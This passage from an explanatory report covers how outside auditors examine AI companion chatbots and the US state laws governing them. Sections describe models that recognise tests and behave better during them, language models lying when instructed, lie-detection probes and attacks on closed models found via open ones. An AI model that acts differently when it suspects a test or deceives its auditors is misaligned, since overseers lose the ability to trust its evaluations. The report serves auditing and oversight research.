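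| Weights, with permission to retrain | The whole model | Does a harmful ability that training suppressed return after a little retraining? |
| Training data | The examples the model learned from | Did the company train the character on conversations in which it begs people to stay? |
| Documents and logs | Internal tests, design decisions, records of use | Did the company find the problem before launch, and how many users has it affected? |
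| Staff interviews | What employees know | Did someone raise the problem without writing it down? |

Suppose a harmful reply opens with four tokens to which the model gives probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.02. An auditor who can see these probabilities can multiply them to find that the opening has a 1 in 5,000 chance of appearing. A tester who could only send messages would need about 15,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. But the calculation covers only one wording, and a model can express the same harmful idea in many ways.

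An auditor usually analyzes activations by training a small program, called a probe, to detect particular information in them. If a probe can tell from the activations which test users are children, that information was available to the model when it continued the romance, though this doesn't prove that the model used it. If no probe can, the model probably failed to detect that the users were children. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are still imperfect.

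The last three rows are a different kind of evidence, not a deeper view of the model. For example, studying the weights would not show an auditor that the company had known about a fault. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, leading companies had at times let outsiders see probabilities and retrain models, but none appeared to have disclosed much about training data or given evaluators more than 20 business days.

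### Whether black-box access is enough

Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need more than the ability to query a model and read its replies. A model accepts so many possible inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they can miss failures that only an unusual input triggers. With white-box access, which includes the model's weights, they can calculate which small changes to an input would push the model towards a bad reply, and use this to guide their search. Researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by developing them on open models and then trying them on the closed ones.

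A black-box tester also can't tell which part of a system is responsible for its behavior. If a companion never encourages self-harm in a test, the model may have learned to reply well, or an output filter may be catching its bad replies. The difference matters because an operator can loosen a filter in a day. When a black-box test finds a failure, it reveals little about the cause, so the developer may train the model on the failed examples without fixing the underlying problem.

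Their paper reviews earlier research and does not compare auditors with different access. It acknowledges that some black-box attacks on language models rival white-box ones, and that attacks written by people are among the most effective. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. Black-box tests show how the system will behave in practice, can be reused on any model, and expose fewer secrets. The two papers are compatible because the minimum can still be too little for some audits.

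A 2025 auditing game by Marks and colleagues, in which teams tried to uncover a model's hidden objective, provides more direct evidence. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the teams with the weights and training data found it, while the one team limited to the API (the interface through which outside software sends a model messages) did not. One team's failure is weak evidence, because that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The other teams had both the weights and the data, so the result can't show which made the difference. The paper also cites a comparison of probes for detecting deception, in which white-box access helped only slightly.

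### An experiment with all three resources

To measure how much each resource contributes to an audit, Goyal and colleagues varied how deep the auditor's access to a model went, how many queries it could make, and how much computing power it had. The auditor was a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit, and its size in parameters (adjustable numbers) stood for computing power. They trained and tested the probe 64 times for every combination of the three resources, then looked for combinations that gave equally good results.

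They did this for three tasks:

- **Estimating a fairness gap.** A classifier that approves 60% of one group and 45% of another has a gap of 0.15. The probe had to estimate the gap from a set of queries and answers.
- **Detecting substituted answers.** A dishonest developer receives one query but reports the model's answer to another. The researchers picked the other query to be as similar as possible while giving the opposite answer with about the same confidence.
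- **Detecting lies.** Language models judged whether statements were true, after an instruction either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if a model told to deceive gave a wrong answer that it otherwise got right.

The measure for the last two tasks is AUROC. In lie detection, this is the chance that the probe scores a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

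| | Fairness gap | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models audited | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B |
| Queries | Between 4 and 100 for each estimate | Up to 1,400 for each model | Between 100 and 3,000 for each model |
| Probe size in parameters | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |
| Gain from more access | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | AUROC rises from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | First visible layer adds 0.13, each later one 0.01 or less |
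| Gain from more queries | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10 with larger probes | Little beyond about 100 | 0.17 without internal layers, 0.06 with them |
| Gain from a larger probe | Error falls by 0.02 to 0.10 | Little beyond the smallest probes | At most 0.035 with 3,000 queries |

The fairness result makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor with enough outputs has nearly everything she needs. But a substituted yes-or-no answer looks just like a real one, so no number of queries helped until the probe had access to more than the answer. The layer nearest the input was useful, probably because it still held traces of the query the model had actually processed.

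In lie detection, more data could partly replace access to a model's internal layers. With 3,000 transcripts and no internal layers, the probe scored 0.90, nearly matching the 0.92 it scored with 100 transcripts and the layer nearest the output. With that layer and all 3,000 transcripts, it scored 0.98. The trade-off varied by model. Full access added 0.21 to the score on Mistral but only 0.08 on Gemma, whose lies were easier to detect from the text. Mistral was the only model on which extra data could fully replace the internal layers.

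Auditors and providers can negotiate over access. If an auditor wants to know how often something happens and the provider refuses to open its model, she could ask for many more free queries instead. But if she suspects that the provider is substituting answers, she should not accept more queries in place of access to the model.

The lie detectors did much worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. With full access and all the data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. When a model gave a different answer under pressure from a harmful request, the Llama and Mistral probes did no better than chance. For some kinds of lie, more access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples.

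### How far the results apply to companions and agents

Two of the three tasks used classifiers with five inputs and fewer than 1,000 parameters, which the researchers trained on synthetic data. The numbers from those tasks are almost no evidence about a companion with billions of parameters. The reasoning behind the fairness result probably does apply to companions. Like fairness, how often a companion responds manipulatively to a goodbye is a matter of its outputs, and De Freitas and colleagues measured it with black-box access. The result on substituted answers may be too pessimistic for companions, since a long reply contains far more information than a yes or no.

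The lie task used real language models, but the lies were short and most followed the researchers' instructions to lie. A companion's false claim to be hurt or to be storing memories is different. The study's nearest equivalent is a model that claims the opposite of its established description of itself. On Llama, the score fell least for these lies, by 0.18, though some of them also followed an instruction to lie. Training a probe also requires labelled examples, and nobody has a large collection of a companion's known lies.

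For agents, the most useful resources may be ones the study did not measure. OpenAI notes that an agent's performance depends on the software and environment around the model as well as the model itself. If the shop's refund agent pays £480 because nobody switched on the approval rule, an auditor will find the cause in the configuration and the audit trail, not in the model's activations. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending their method to documents and logs, which would make it much more relevant to agents.

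### Checking that the audited system is the real one

A provider controls an auditor's connection to its system, so it could send her messages to a model with stricter filters or make its classifiers more cautious during the audit. Casper and colleagues also warn that if a provider knows the test questions, it could correct the replies to those questions alone.

The system an auditor tests can also differ from the one the public uses for innocent reasons, because many testers use an API instead of the public app. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, needed special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to study this difference for a mental-health evaluation in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations with 77 model versions.

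The least demanding way to check that the audited version behaves like the public app is to open ordinary accounts without telling the provider and send the same messages to both. If the audited version replied harmfully in 2% of conversations and the public app in 6%, the auditor would need about 375 conversations with each for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. She should match the age of the accounts, their stored memories and the date of the test. Otherwise, an ordinary product difference could look like cheating by the provider.

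On the provider's premises, the auditor can also check that the model file she tested has the same hash as the one on the servers that answer the public. She should choose the servers herself and compare the prompts and filters too, since a provider could change those without changing the model. She could also run a sample of logged public conversations through the audited model. If it gives the logged replies very low probabilities, another model or other settings probably produced them.

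A provider determined enough to falsify its servers and logs could get past all of these checks. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four levels of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, and an auditor can rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels not yet feasible. The first level matches current best practice, and they recommend the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

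### Checking whether the model recognises the test

An auditor can have the right system and still see unusual behaviour, because models sometimes recognise a test. Tests often contain invented names, tidy problems and temptations that are too convenient to be realistic. A model may have read about such tests in its training data, or learned in training that good behaviour earns a reward in situations that look like them. Järviniemi and colleagues could not rule out that the later Anthropic models behaved better partly because they recognised the tests. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, reports in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that its earlier work with OpenAI showed that recognising a test affects a model's behaviour.

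If the provider shares the model's written reasoning, the auditor can search it for mentions of a test. But a model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so comparing its behaviour is more reliable. She could run the same scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one built from realistic details, and see whether the model behaves better in the first. This measures the effect of the obvious signs, but the realistic version may contain others that she has overlooked. Comparing test results with logs of similar real conversations avoids this problem, because real users aren't testing the model.

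With white-box access, she could also look for an activation pattern that appears when the model recognises a test, suppress it, and rerun the scenario. If the model then behaves worse, its good behaviour may have depended on recognising the test. But suppressing any pattern can damage a model, so she should also suppress an unrelated pattern of similar strength and check that this doesn't worsen its behaviour too.

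A substituted system and a model that recognises tests look the same from outside, because in both cases the auditor sees better behaviour than the public does. Comparing the hashes and settings with those of the public system can distinguish the two cases. If they match, the provider hasn't swapped the system, and the auditor can examine the model's behaviour.

### Why providers limit access

Providers have three main reasons for limiting auditors' access. Training methods and internal tests are trade secrets, and an auditor might take them to a competitor. Someone who copied the weights could run the model without paying and retrain it to remove its safeguards. Logs contain users' conversations, which in a companion app may be the most private things they have ever written.

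All three concerns are reasonable, but companies can also use them to hide embarrassing findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, after both had publicly endorsed the evaluators' editorial independence. One person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information the companies call intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge risk. Refusing deeper access also doesn't fully protect secrets. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary API access to extract training data and train imitations of a model.

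### Secure interfaces and on-site review

With a secure interface, the auditor sends her analysis to the provider's computers and gets back only the results. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto" white-box access, because she can run any analysis without being able to copy the weights. In one version, she develops her tests on a mock model and mock data, then submits them to run on the real ones. Some combinations of results could still let her reconstruct the weights, so the two sides need a way to settle disputes over particular requests. The provider runs the computers, so she also has to check that it used the right model.

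On-site review lets an auditor work more freely. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) suggests giving general auditors access to policies and financial records through normal company systems. Technical evaluators would see weights and test logs only in rooms with no outside network and no way to export data. Casper and colleagues cite nuclear inspectors, who visit facilities in person, and financial auditors, who face penalties for leaks under their contracts and professional rules.

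A provider can share patterns from private conversations instead of the text. *AI safety gaps* (Fried and Mills, 2026) reports that AI companies scanned a week of user chats for Transluce and sent it anonymised patterns, which Transluce used to make its simulated users more realistic. This protects users well, but the auditor has to trust the company's scan, so it would be a poor way to investigate a company suspected of hiding bad conversations.

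### Embedded evaluators

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside the company for weeks or months. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends giving them employee-like access to systems, staff and documents, with continuous assessment and a public report at least every quarter. An evaluator who stays can follow up a worrying result and check whether the company fixed the problem. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) adds that tests of a finished model come too late for problems that arise during development or when the company uses the model internally.

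Leading AI companies promised such access in September. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of a six-week visit that starts in early December. Readers can compare those terms with the conditions in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories.

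| | Open letter | Transluce's pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Equal to that of highly privileged employees | Selected models, raw reasoning, transcripts and safety documents; OpenAI decides on further requests |
| Publication | Evaluators control the content, with only time-limited redactions to protect specific interests | Transluce controls the content, but OpenAI can request redactions of any non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
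| Payment | None that depends on the findings | None; OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Contact with the board | Prompt and unfiltered | Transluce can go to a board safety committee, which gets the unredacted report |

The pilot meets the letter's conditions on payment and the board fairly well, but falls short on access and publication. Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. But Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions, so readers can judge how much weight to give the report.

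Access to staff is also restricted. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo Research's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This would probably deter employees from raising complaints. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the assessments, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees.

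These programmes cover the developers of the most advanced models. The operator of a small companion app often rents its model from another company, so it can't give an auditor the weights. An auditor doing the child safety audit required by California's SB 1119 could still examine the operator's instructions, filters, memory system, logs and experiments on engagement. She would need the model provider's cooperation to answer questions about the model itself, and that provider may not be a party to the audit.

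## What the law requires of companion chatbot operators

Access to a system helps an auditor only if she has a standard to judge it by, and until recently companion chatbot operators set their own standards. Since November 2025, American states have imposed legal duties on them. Anyone with an ordinary account can check whether an operator meets some of these duties, but checking the rest requires the operator's records.

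### From reminders to limits on design

New York passed the first of these laws with its 2025 budget, and the law took effect that November. As Pluribus News' *N.Y. enacts companion chatbot guardrails* reports, operators must keep reminding users that they are not talking to a human and must refer anyone who expresses thoughts of suicide or self-harm to a crisis service. The state attorney general can seek up to $15,000 a day for a violation, but operators don't have to file reports, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

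California's SB 243 followed on 1 January 2026. Its text, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), requires operators to give notice that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might otherwise mistake it for a human. Operators must also maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and publish its details. If they know a user is a minor, they must disclose that the chatbot is AI, suggest a break at least every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. From 1 July 2027, operators must report every year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

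Twelve states had companion chatbot laws by September 2026, but only those in New York, California and Hawaii were in force. The other nine take effect in 2027. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the twelve laws, which all require disclosure and a crisis protocol but differ on much else. Washington forbids chatbots to claim to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only when the user is a minor. Oregon requires operators to use clinical expertise to decide what happens if someone is still suicidal after a first referral.

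California and New York then each adopted a second, much stricter law. In 2025, Governor Newsom of California vetoed a bill to keep minors away from any companion that could foreseeably cause certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. On 10 September 2026 he signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine. OpenAI (2026) had written to Newsom in support of the bill, although Raine's parents had sued the company over his death. On 28 October, New York's governor signed S9051B, which bans twelve categories of "unsafe" features for minors (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

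### What would show a breach

| Duty | Evidence of a breach | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users they are talking to AI | A recorded session without the notice | Anyone with an account |
| Maintain a crisis protocol | Test conversations in which a user mentions suicide and gets no referral | Anyone with an account, but the failure rate in real use requires logs |
| Check ages | A child's test account that receives the adult version | Outside testers for single cases, the operator for error rates |
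| Restrict design, such as memory or session length | A child's account that can keep chatting past the limit | Outside testers |
| Prevent certain statements | Transcripts, and in some states proof that the operator's precautions were inadequate | Outside testers for the transcripts, the operator for the precautions |
| Publish a safety policy | A missing policy, or one that the product contradicts | Anyone for the first, often only the operator for the second |
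| Report to the state | A missing report, or a figure that doesn't match the logs | The state for the first, the operator for the second |

Failure to disclose that a companion is software is the easiest breach to prove, but disclosure may be the least useful protection. People can know they are talking to software and still depend on it. ITIF argues that most users ignore warning labels and that children don't always understand them.

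California's annual reports will be hard to interpret. Operators must report how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols. In the earlier example, about 96% of the crisis classifier's alarms were false, so the count would fall by only about 4% if the classifier missed every real case. The state therefore couldn't tell from the count whether the protocol worked. The law also doesn't require operators to report anything that would establish a connection between chatbot use and suicidal thoughts, although ITIF describes the reports as covering that connection.

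The evidence needed to show that an operator broke a rule against certain companion statements depends on the legal standard. Many states require operators to take "reasonable measures" to prevent such statements. A transcript containing one shows that the measures failed once, but a prosecutor still has to show that they were unreasonable. A high failure rate across hundreds of test conversations would help, as would internal records showing that the operator knew about the problem. Connecticut instead forbids operators to offer minors a companion if it is reasonably foreseeable that the companion is capable of certain harmful interactions. There, a published test that had already produced such an interaction could be strong evidence.

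Colorado's attorney general has proposed rules that explain the term "reasonable". The factors would include how effective the available safeguards are and how well the operator tested, monitored, fixed and documented its system. Tobey and colleagues think other states may use the final rules as a reference. Such rules would help auditors, who could then check for specific records instead of arguing about what "reasonable" means.

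### What SB 1119 requires

Most of SB 1119's duties start on 1 July 2027 and apply only to operators that admit children. An operator that excludes children must check users' ages and publish how it does so. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that apps will mostly rely on an age signal, which the phone's operating system creates from the age entered at setup. On the web, where there may be no signal, operators will have to follow forthcoming state regulations. The draft regulations do not accept self-declared ages. An operator can skip the age check if it gives everyone the protections for children.

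These checks matter because a protection that depends on age works only once the company knows the user's age, a point *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026) makes about providers' own rules against child users. But if a father sets up a phone as his own and gives it to his daughter, the app will receive an adult signal, and the operator could treat her as an adult while still following the law.

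The final text of *SB 1119* (GovBuddy, 2026) requires operators to assess the risks of a new or substantially modified companion before releasing it. The assessment must cover physical and financial harm, severe psychological harm, serious intrusions on privacy, and unlawful discrimination. The operator must describe its tests and, if it used only public benchmarks, justify that choice. It must then reduce the risks it identified. The assessment can stay private, but the operator must publish a child safety policy that describes its protections in general terms.

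If the operator determines that a child is in credible and imminent danger of suicide or self-harm, it must do more than provide a hotline number. It must either notify a linked parent, if doing so doesn't put the child at risk, or connect the child directly to a crisis line.

Several default settings also become compulsory, and only a parent can change them. Notifications and memory of earlier conversations are off, and use is limited to one hour per continuous session and two hours a day. The daily limit applies separately to each operator, across all its companions, so a child could spend two hours on each of three competing apps. For users aged 16 and 17, the text appears to let operators leave memory on if they have effective controls to stop safety measures degrading, the weakness OpenAI acknowledged in ChatGPT.

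Operators must take reasonable measures to prevent their companions from engaging in fourteen kinds of conduct towards children. These include encouraging self-harm, discouraging a child from taking breaks, claiming to have emotions, simulating romantic interest, encouraging reliance on the companion for emotional support, and asking for purchases to keep the relationship going. The rule on breaks would often cover the manipulative goodbyes that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

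SB 1119 requires operators to let outsiders report incidents directly to them, and it gives the attorney general until 1 January 2028 to set up a separate complaint channel. It also requires an independent child safety audit, which larger operators must complete by 2029.

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and up to $15,000 for each intentional one. One negligent violation that affected 10,000 children could cost an operator up to $50 million. Children and their parents can sue for actual damages, but only over the crisis protocol, the safeguards and default settings, the AI notices and the barred conduct. They can't use this law to sue over a missing risk assessment or a failure to check ages. They must also show actual harm, and emotional harm counts only if it amounts to serious emotional distress.

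SB 1119 seems to leave a six-month gap in protections for minors. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacement duties don't start until July. Until then, operators in California will still need a crisis protocol and a notice for users who might be misled, but neither law will require break reminders for minors or specific measures against sexual material. Families also lose the $1,000 minimum for breaches of the deleted duties, because SB 1119 offers only actual damages.

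### How New York's second law differs

S9051B, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), covers more products and bans more features than SB 1119.

| | California's SB 1119 | New York's S9051B |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Chatbots that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Almost any generative chatbot that gives ongoing, adaptive responses, with exceptions such as customer service |
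| Users of unknown age | The operator checks their age or treats them as children | The operator can't give them the banned features until it has determined that they are adults |
| Relationships | Bars simulated romance, but not friendship as such | Bars any suggestion of a personal relationship |
| Memory | Generally off, unless a parent turns it on | Bars the use of personal matters from any earlier session |
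| Standard | Reasonable measures to prevent barred statements | A ban on features that generate them |
| Maximum penalty | $5,000 or $15,000 per affected child for each violation | $25,000 per violation |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | The attorney general |
| Start | Mostly 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 |

A sixteen-year-old's companion chatbot might ask him on Thursday how Wednesday's exam went. In California, the question could be lawful if the operator has the required controls or a parent has turned memory on. It probably wouldn't be lawful in New York, because the exam is a personal matter from an earlier session. His parents couldn't authorise the question in New York.

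The same rule could make companions less safe because it bars using information about a minor's mental health from an earlier session, with no exception for safety. ChatGPT's "safety summaries", which carry warning signs from one conversation to the next, appear to do what the rule bars. California's definition of memory, by contrast, excludes information needed to keep a child safe. New York's attorney general can issue rules under the law, and a safety exception would be a good first one.

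A ban makes a breach easier to prove, since the attorney general needs little more than a transcript. But no provider can prevent every bad reply. Suppose an app has 100,000 conversations a week with minors in New York and 1 in 5,000 contains a banned statement. If each of those 20 conversations counts as a violation, the operator could owe up to $500,000 a week. However, the law bans providing unsafe "features", so a court might treat a feature as a single violation regardless of how many banned replies it produced.

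Some of the bans are also vague. In Levy (2026), *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection nonprofit, asks where ordinary responsiveness ends and prohibited behaviour begins. Under the ban on flattery, for example, a tutor bot that tells a child "great work" after a mediocre essay might be breaking the law, and two auditors could easily disagree about whether it was.

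### Rules in the EU, Australia and China

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has also required providers to ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious, but it doesn't require repeated reminders. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans using manipulative techniques or exploiting a person's age if this distorts behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The maximum fine for breaching Article 5 is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But a regulator has to prove the effect on behaviour and the likely harm, which is much harder than producing a transcript of a conversation.

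Australia's rules focus on content. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion services to protect children from sexual material and material that promotes suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. The riskier services must also check users' ages.

China has paid more attention to how long people use companions and what happens in a crisis. A December 2025 draft of its rules on human-like AI services required a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a human takeover when a user explicitly threatened suicide. China has since issued final rules. A human takeover goes well beyond the referrals American states require, but it also means an employee reads the conversation.

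### What Congress has done

No federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harms to children or guard against them, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) noted on 30 November. Several bills would change this. The GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors, passed the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously in April but had no floor vote scheduled by early summer, according to Tech Policy Press' *States Step In Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids*. In June the House passed the KIDS Act, which includes crisis referrals. The CHATBOT Act focuses on parental controls, and the U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would require safety by design and independent audits.

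Congress could also override the states' laws, but so far it hasn't. It dropped a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a 2025 budget bill after widespread opposition from the states, StateScoop reports. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and in December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge some of their AI laws in court. But an executive order can't repeal a state law, and this one exempted child-safety laws from the federal override it proposed.

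### Whether a list of duties is enough

Critics disagree about whether legislators should list specific duties or impose a general duty of care, which would require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. ITIF prefers transparency and targeted safeguards because it fears that a vague duty would lead companies to block helpful conversations. It also opposes mandatory time limits, which children can evade by opening more accounts.

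ITIF also warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce a patchwork that makes compliance harder without protecting children. This worry seems overstated for disclosure and crisis referrals, because all twelve states require both and an operator could follow the strictest version. It is more convincing for design rules, because if California allows a safety feature that New York forbids, an operator has to build two versions or drop the feature everywhere.

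ITIF's defence of flattery is weaker. ITIF cites a study in which users preferred sycophantic models even when the models gave bad advice, and concludes that users will most enjoy affirming language in a safe system. But people can prefer something that harms them, so it is a concern that users preferred these models despite the bad advice.

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose a duty of care and to require child-safety tests with public results. It cites an October review by the watchdog Common Sense Media, which found that ChatGPT for Teens did not reliably refer teenagers in crisis to a hotline or a professional. The group thinks OpenAI could probably have caught this failure if the law had required a risk assessment. But OpenAI was already testing its replies to suicidal users and reporting high scores, so a duty to test would have added little unless someone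 outside the company could check the tests.

In *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care*, the group's policy director, Nonnecke (2026), points out that safety laws didn't destroy the car and toy industries. She adds that a standard of reasonableness would require less of a startup than of a large company. But car and toy makers also have to meet detailed technical standards, and laboratories can test whether their products comply. Her comparison therefore supports specific, measurable rules at least as much as a general duty.

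But there is little evidence behind many of the specific rules. The Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found little scientific evidence that particular design features cause emotional harm across the population, though a growing number of studies find a correlation. A two-hour limit is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown that it works better than a three-hour limit or no limit. TechNet, an industry group, objected that California was adding to SB 243 before anyone could tell whether it worked. This uncertainty is a good reason to measure the effects of these laws, but a weak reason to wait, since children are already using the products.

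The Children's Advocacy Institute and the Parent Collective wanted California to go further than the June draft of SB 1119 by adding provisions from New York's bill, according to *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of the draft by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Legislators partly agreed, and the final law bars simulated romance and encouraging emotional reliance, which the draft did not list. But they also removed punitive damages and a yearly public report by the attorney general.

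The committee's April analysis of a parallel bill, also titled *Companion chatbots* (2026), lists other requests. The Children's Advocacy Institute wanted the law to cover "substantial" as well as "severe" psychological harm, and wanted risk assessments to consider whether a model recognises a test and cheats. Consumer Attorneys of California asked for a general duty of care. The final text includes none of these. Legislators did use such a standard of care in another law that Newsom signed the same day, which makes large social media platforms liable if they fail to exercise ordinary care and a child is injured, according to Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026).

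A list of duties gives auditors something definite to test, while a duty of care can also cover harms that nobody thought to list. California could cover some of those harms with a small change to its law. The June draft required operators to reduce any child safety risk, but the final law covers only risks "identified in the risk assessment". This gives operators an incentive to look less carefully, so that they have fewer risks to fix. Restoring the earlier wording would remove that incentive.

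## Mandatory audits in California and the record of earlier audit laws

SB 1119 lets operators assess their own risks, but it requires the larger ones to hire an independent auditor to check that they follow the law. As of July 2026, California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, according to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a related bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York City and the EU already had audit laws for other kinds of software, and the record of those laws suggests which parts of California's audit are likely to be weak.

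### How the child safety audit works

Many summaries of SB 1119 still describe annual audits under rules written by the Attorney General, which come from earlier drafts. The final text, which GovBuddy reproduces, has two versions of the audit section, 21814. The second applies if AB 1405, a law on AI auditors, becomes law and takes effect by 1 January 2027. California enacted AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and most of the state's laws take effect on the following 1 January, so the second version should apply. It sets out these steps:

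1. The operator has its first audit by 1 January 2029, or before it first releases a companion if that is later.
2. It gives the auditor access to all documentation "reasonably necessary" for her work. It may make her read this on its premises and restrict copying and note-taking.
3. She writes a report on whether the operator has set up and followed policies that comply with the law. The report covers the operator's protections for children, the tests of whether they work, any material deviations from the law and the senior staff in charge.
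4. Within 30 business days, the operator sends the Attorney General a summary of her findings. A company officer attests that the summary is accurate, but not under penalty of perjury.
5. Within 90 days of receiving the report, the operator posts a high-level summary on its website.
6. The operator has a new audit every two years. It also needs one before releasing a substantial modification if its own risk assessment shows an increased risk to children.

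One audit can cover a set of comparable companions, and an audit done to comply with another law counts if its scope is substantially similar. The operator must keep the full report while the companion is in use and for five years afterward.

The Attorney General can obtain the full report only "for cause", and the operator can redact trade secrets and private information. The report stays confidential, but the Attorney General can use it to enforce the law. If an auditor found that an operator never retested its crisis protocol after changing models, the operator's summary might mention only that the auditor "recommended more frequent testing". The Attorney General would then have little cause to request the full report. Parents' complaints or published outside tests could supply a cause, but the law doesn't define the term. District attorneys can also sue under SB 1119, but the law gives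 them no similar right to the report.

### What the auditor may never see

SB 1119 defines the audit as a check of "internal controls, processes, and systems", so it is mostly a governance audit, which examines a company's procedures. Auditors have a right to documentation, but the law doesn't guarantee them access to the model or require them to talk to the companion. It is unclear from the text whether stored conversations count as documentation.

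An auditor who read only documents could give a good report to the companion app whose timer kept sending unprompted messages against its written policy. An auditor is free to install the app and find the fault, but an operator that wants a cheap audit could choose one who wouldn't. Access to documents is still valuable because it can reveal failed internal tests that an outsider with an ordinary account would not find.

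The *Parents & Kids Safe AI Act*, a ballot measure proposed by OpenAI and the nonprofit Common Sense Media, was stricter about testing. It would have required the Attorney General to make auditors test a system's actual outputs through controlled test accounts, including by deliberately trying to provoke failures. But it defined severe harm as significant physical injury from suicide, self-harm or threats of violence, so auditors would have tested for a much narrower set of harms than SB 1119 covers.

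Models can also change many times in the two years between audits. In 2025, OpenAI replaced one version of GPT-5 with another after seven weeks, and at that pace an operator would release about 15 versions between audits. An operator needs an earlier audit only if it finds, itself, that a change increases the risk.

The law also sets no pass mark, so an operator with a poor audit report can keep its companion running unless a prosecutor acts on the underlying violations.

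### Which companies the audit leaves out

Until 2032, the audit requirement doesn't apply to an operator that had less than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold counts the company's total revenue, not just what it earns from companions. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Snap are all above it, so the requirement would apply to them if their chatbots meet the law's definition of a companion and admit children.

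Dedicated companion companies are mostly far smaller. A legislative fiscal analysis of SB 1119 cites an estimate that more than 100 companion apps are in use worldwide. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, estimated in August 2025 that all such apps together would take in about $120 million that year. That figure leaves out subscriptions sold on the web, but even a company that earned all of it would earn less than a quarter of the threshold. The exemption therefore probably covers Replika, Nomi, Chai and Paradot. Talkie is harder to classify because its owner, MiniMax, also sells AI models.

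These small companies include some of the worst performers in outside tests. Replika, for example, did far worse than GPT-5.5 in the tests by Liao and colleagues. The exemption has a reasonable purpose, though. The American Innovators Network argued that audits would impose disproportionate costs on the startups it represents, according to the Assembly committee's July analysis of SB 1119. A $300,000 audit would cost a company with $30 million in revenue 1% of that revenue, compared with 0.06% for a company with $500 million. But a threshold based on the number of child users would match the risk better, and the state could subsidise audits for small companies that exceed it.

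The requirement also covers only operators that admit children. In October 2025, Character.AI announced a ban on users under 18, so it would not need an audit, whatever its revenue. An operator with such a ban must still check ages, but no auditor has to find out how many children get past the check.

Large companies may also be able to use the exemption. The text has no rule for adding up the revenue of affiliated companies, so a large group might try to run its companion through a small subsidiary. The exemption ends in January 2032, when today's sixteen-year-olds will be about 21.

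### How legislators dropped the audit and brought it back

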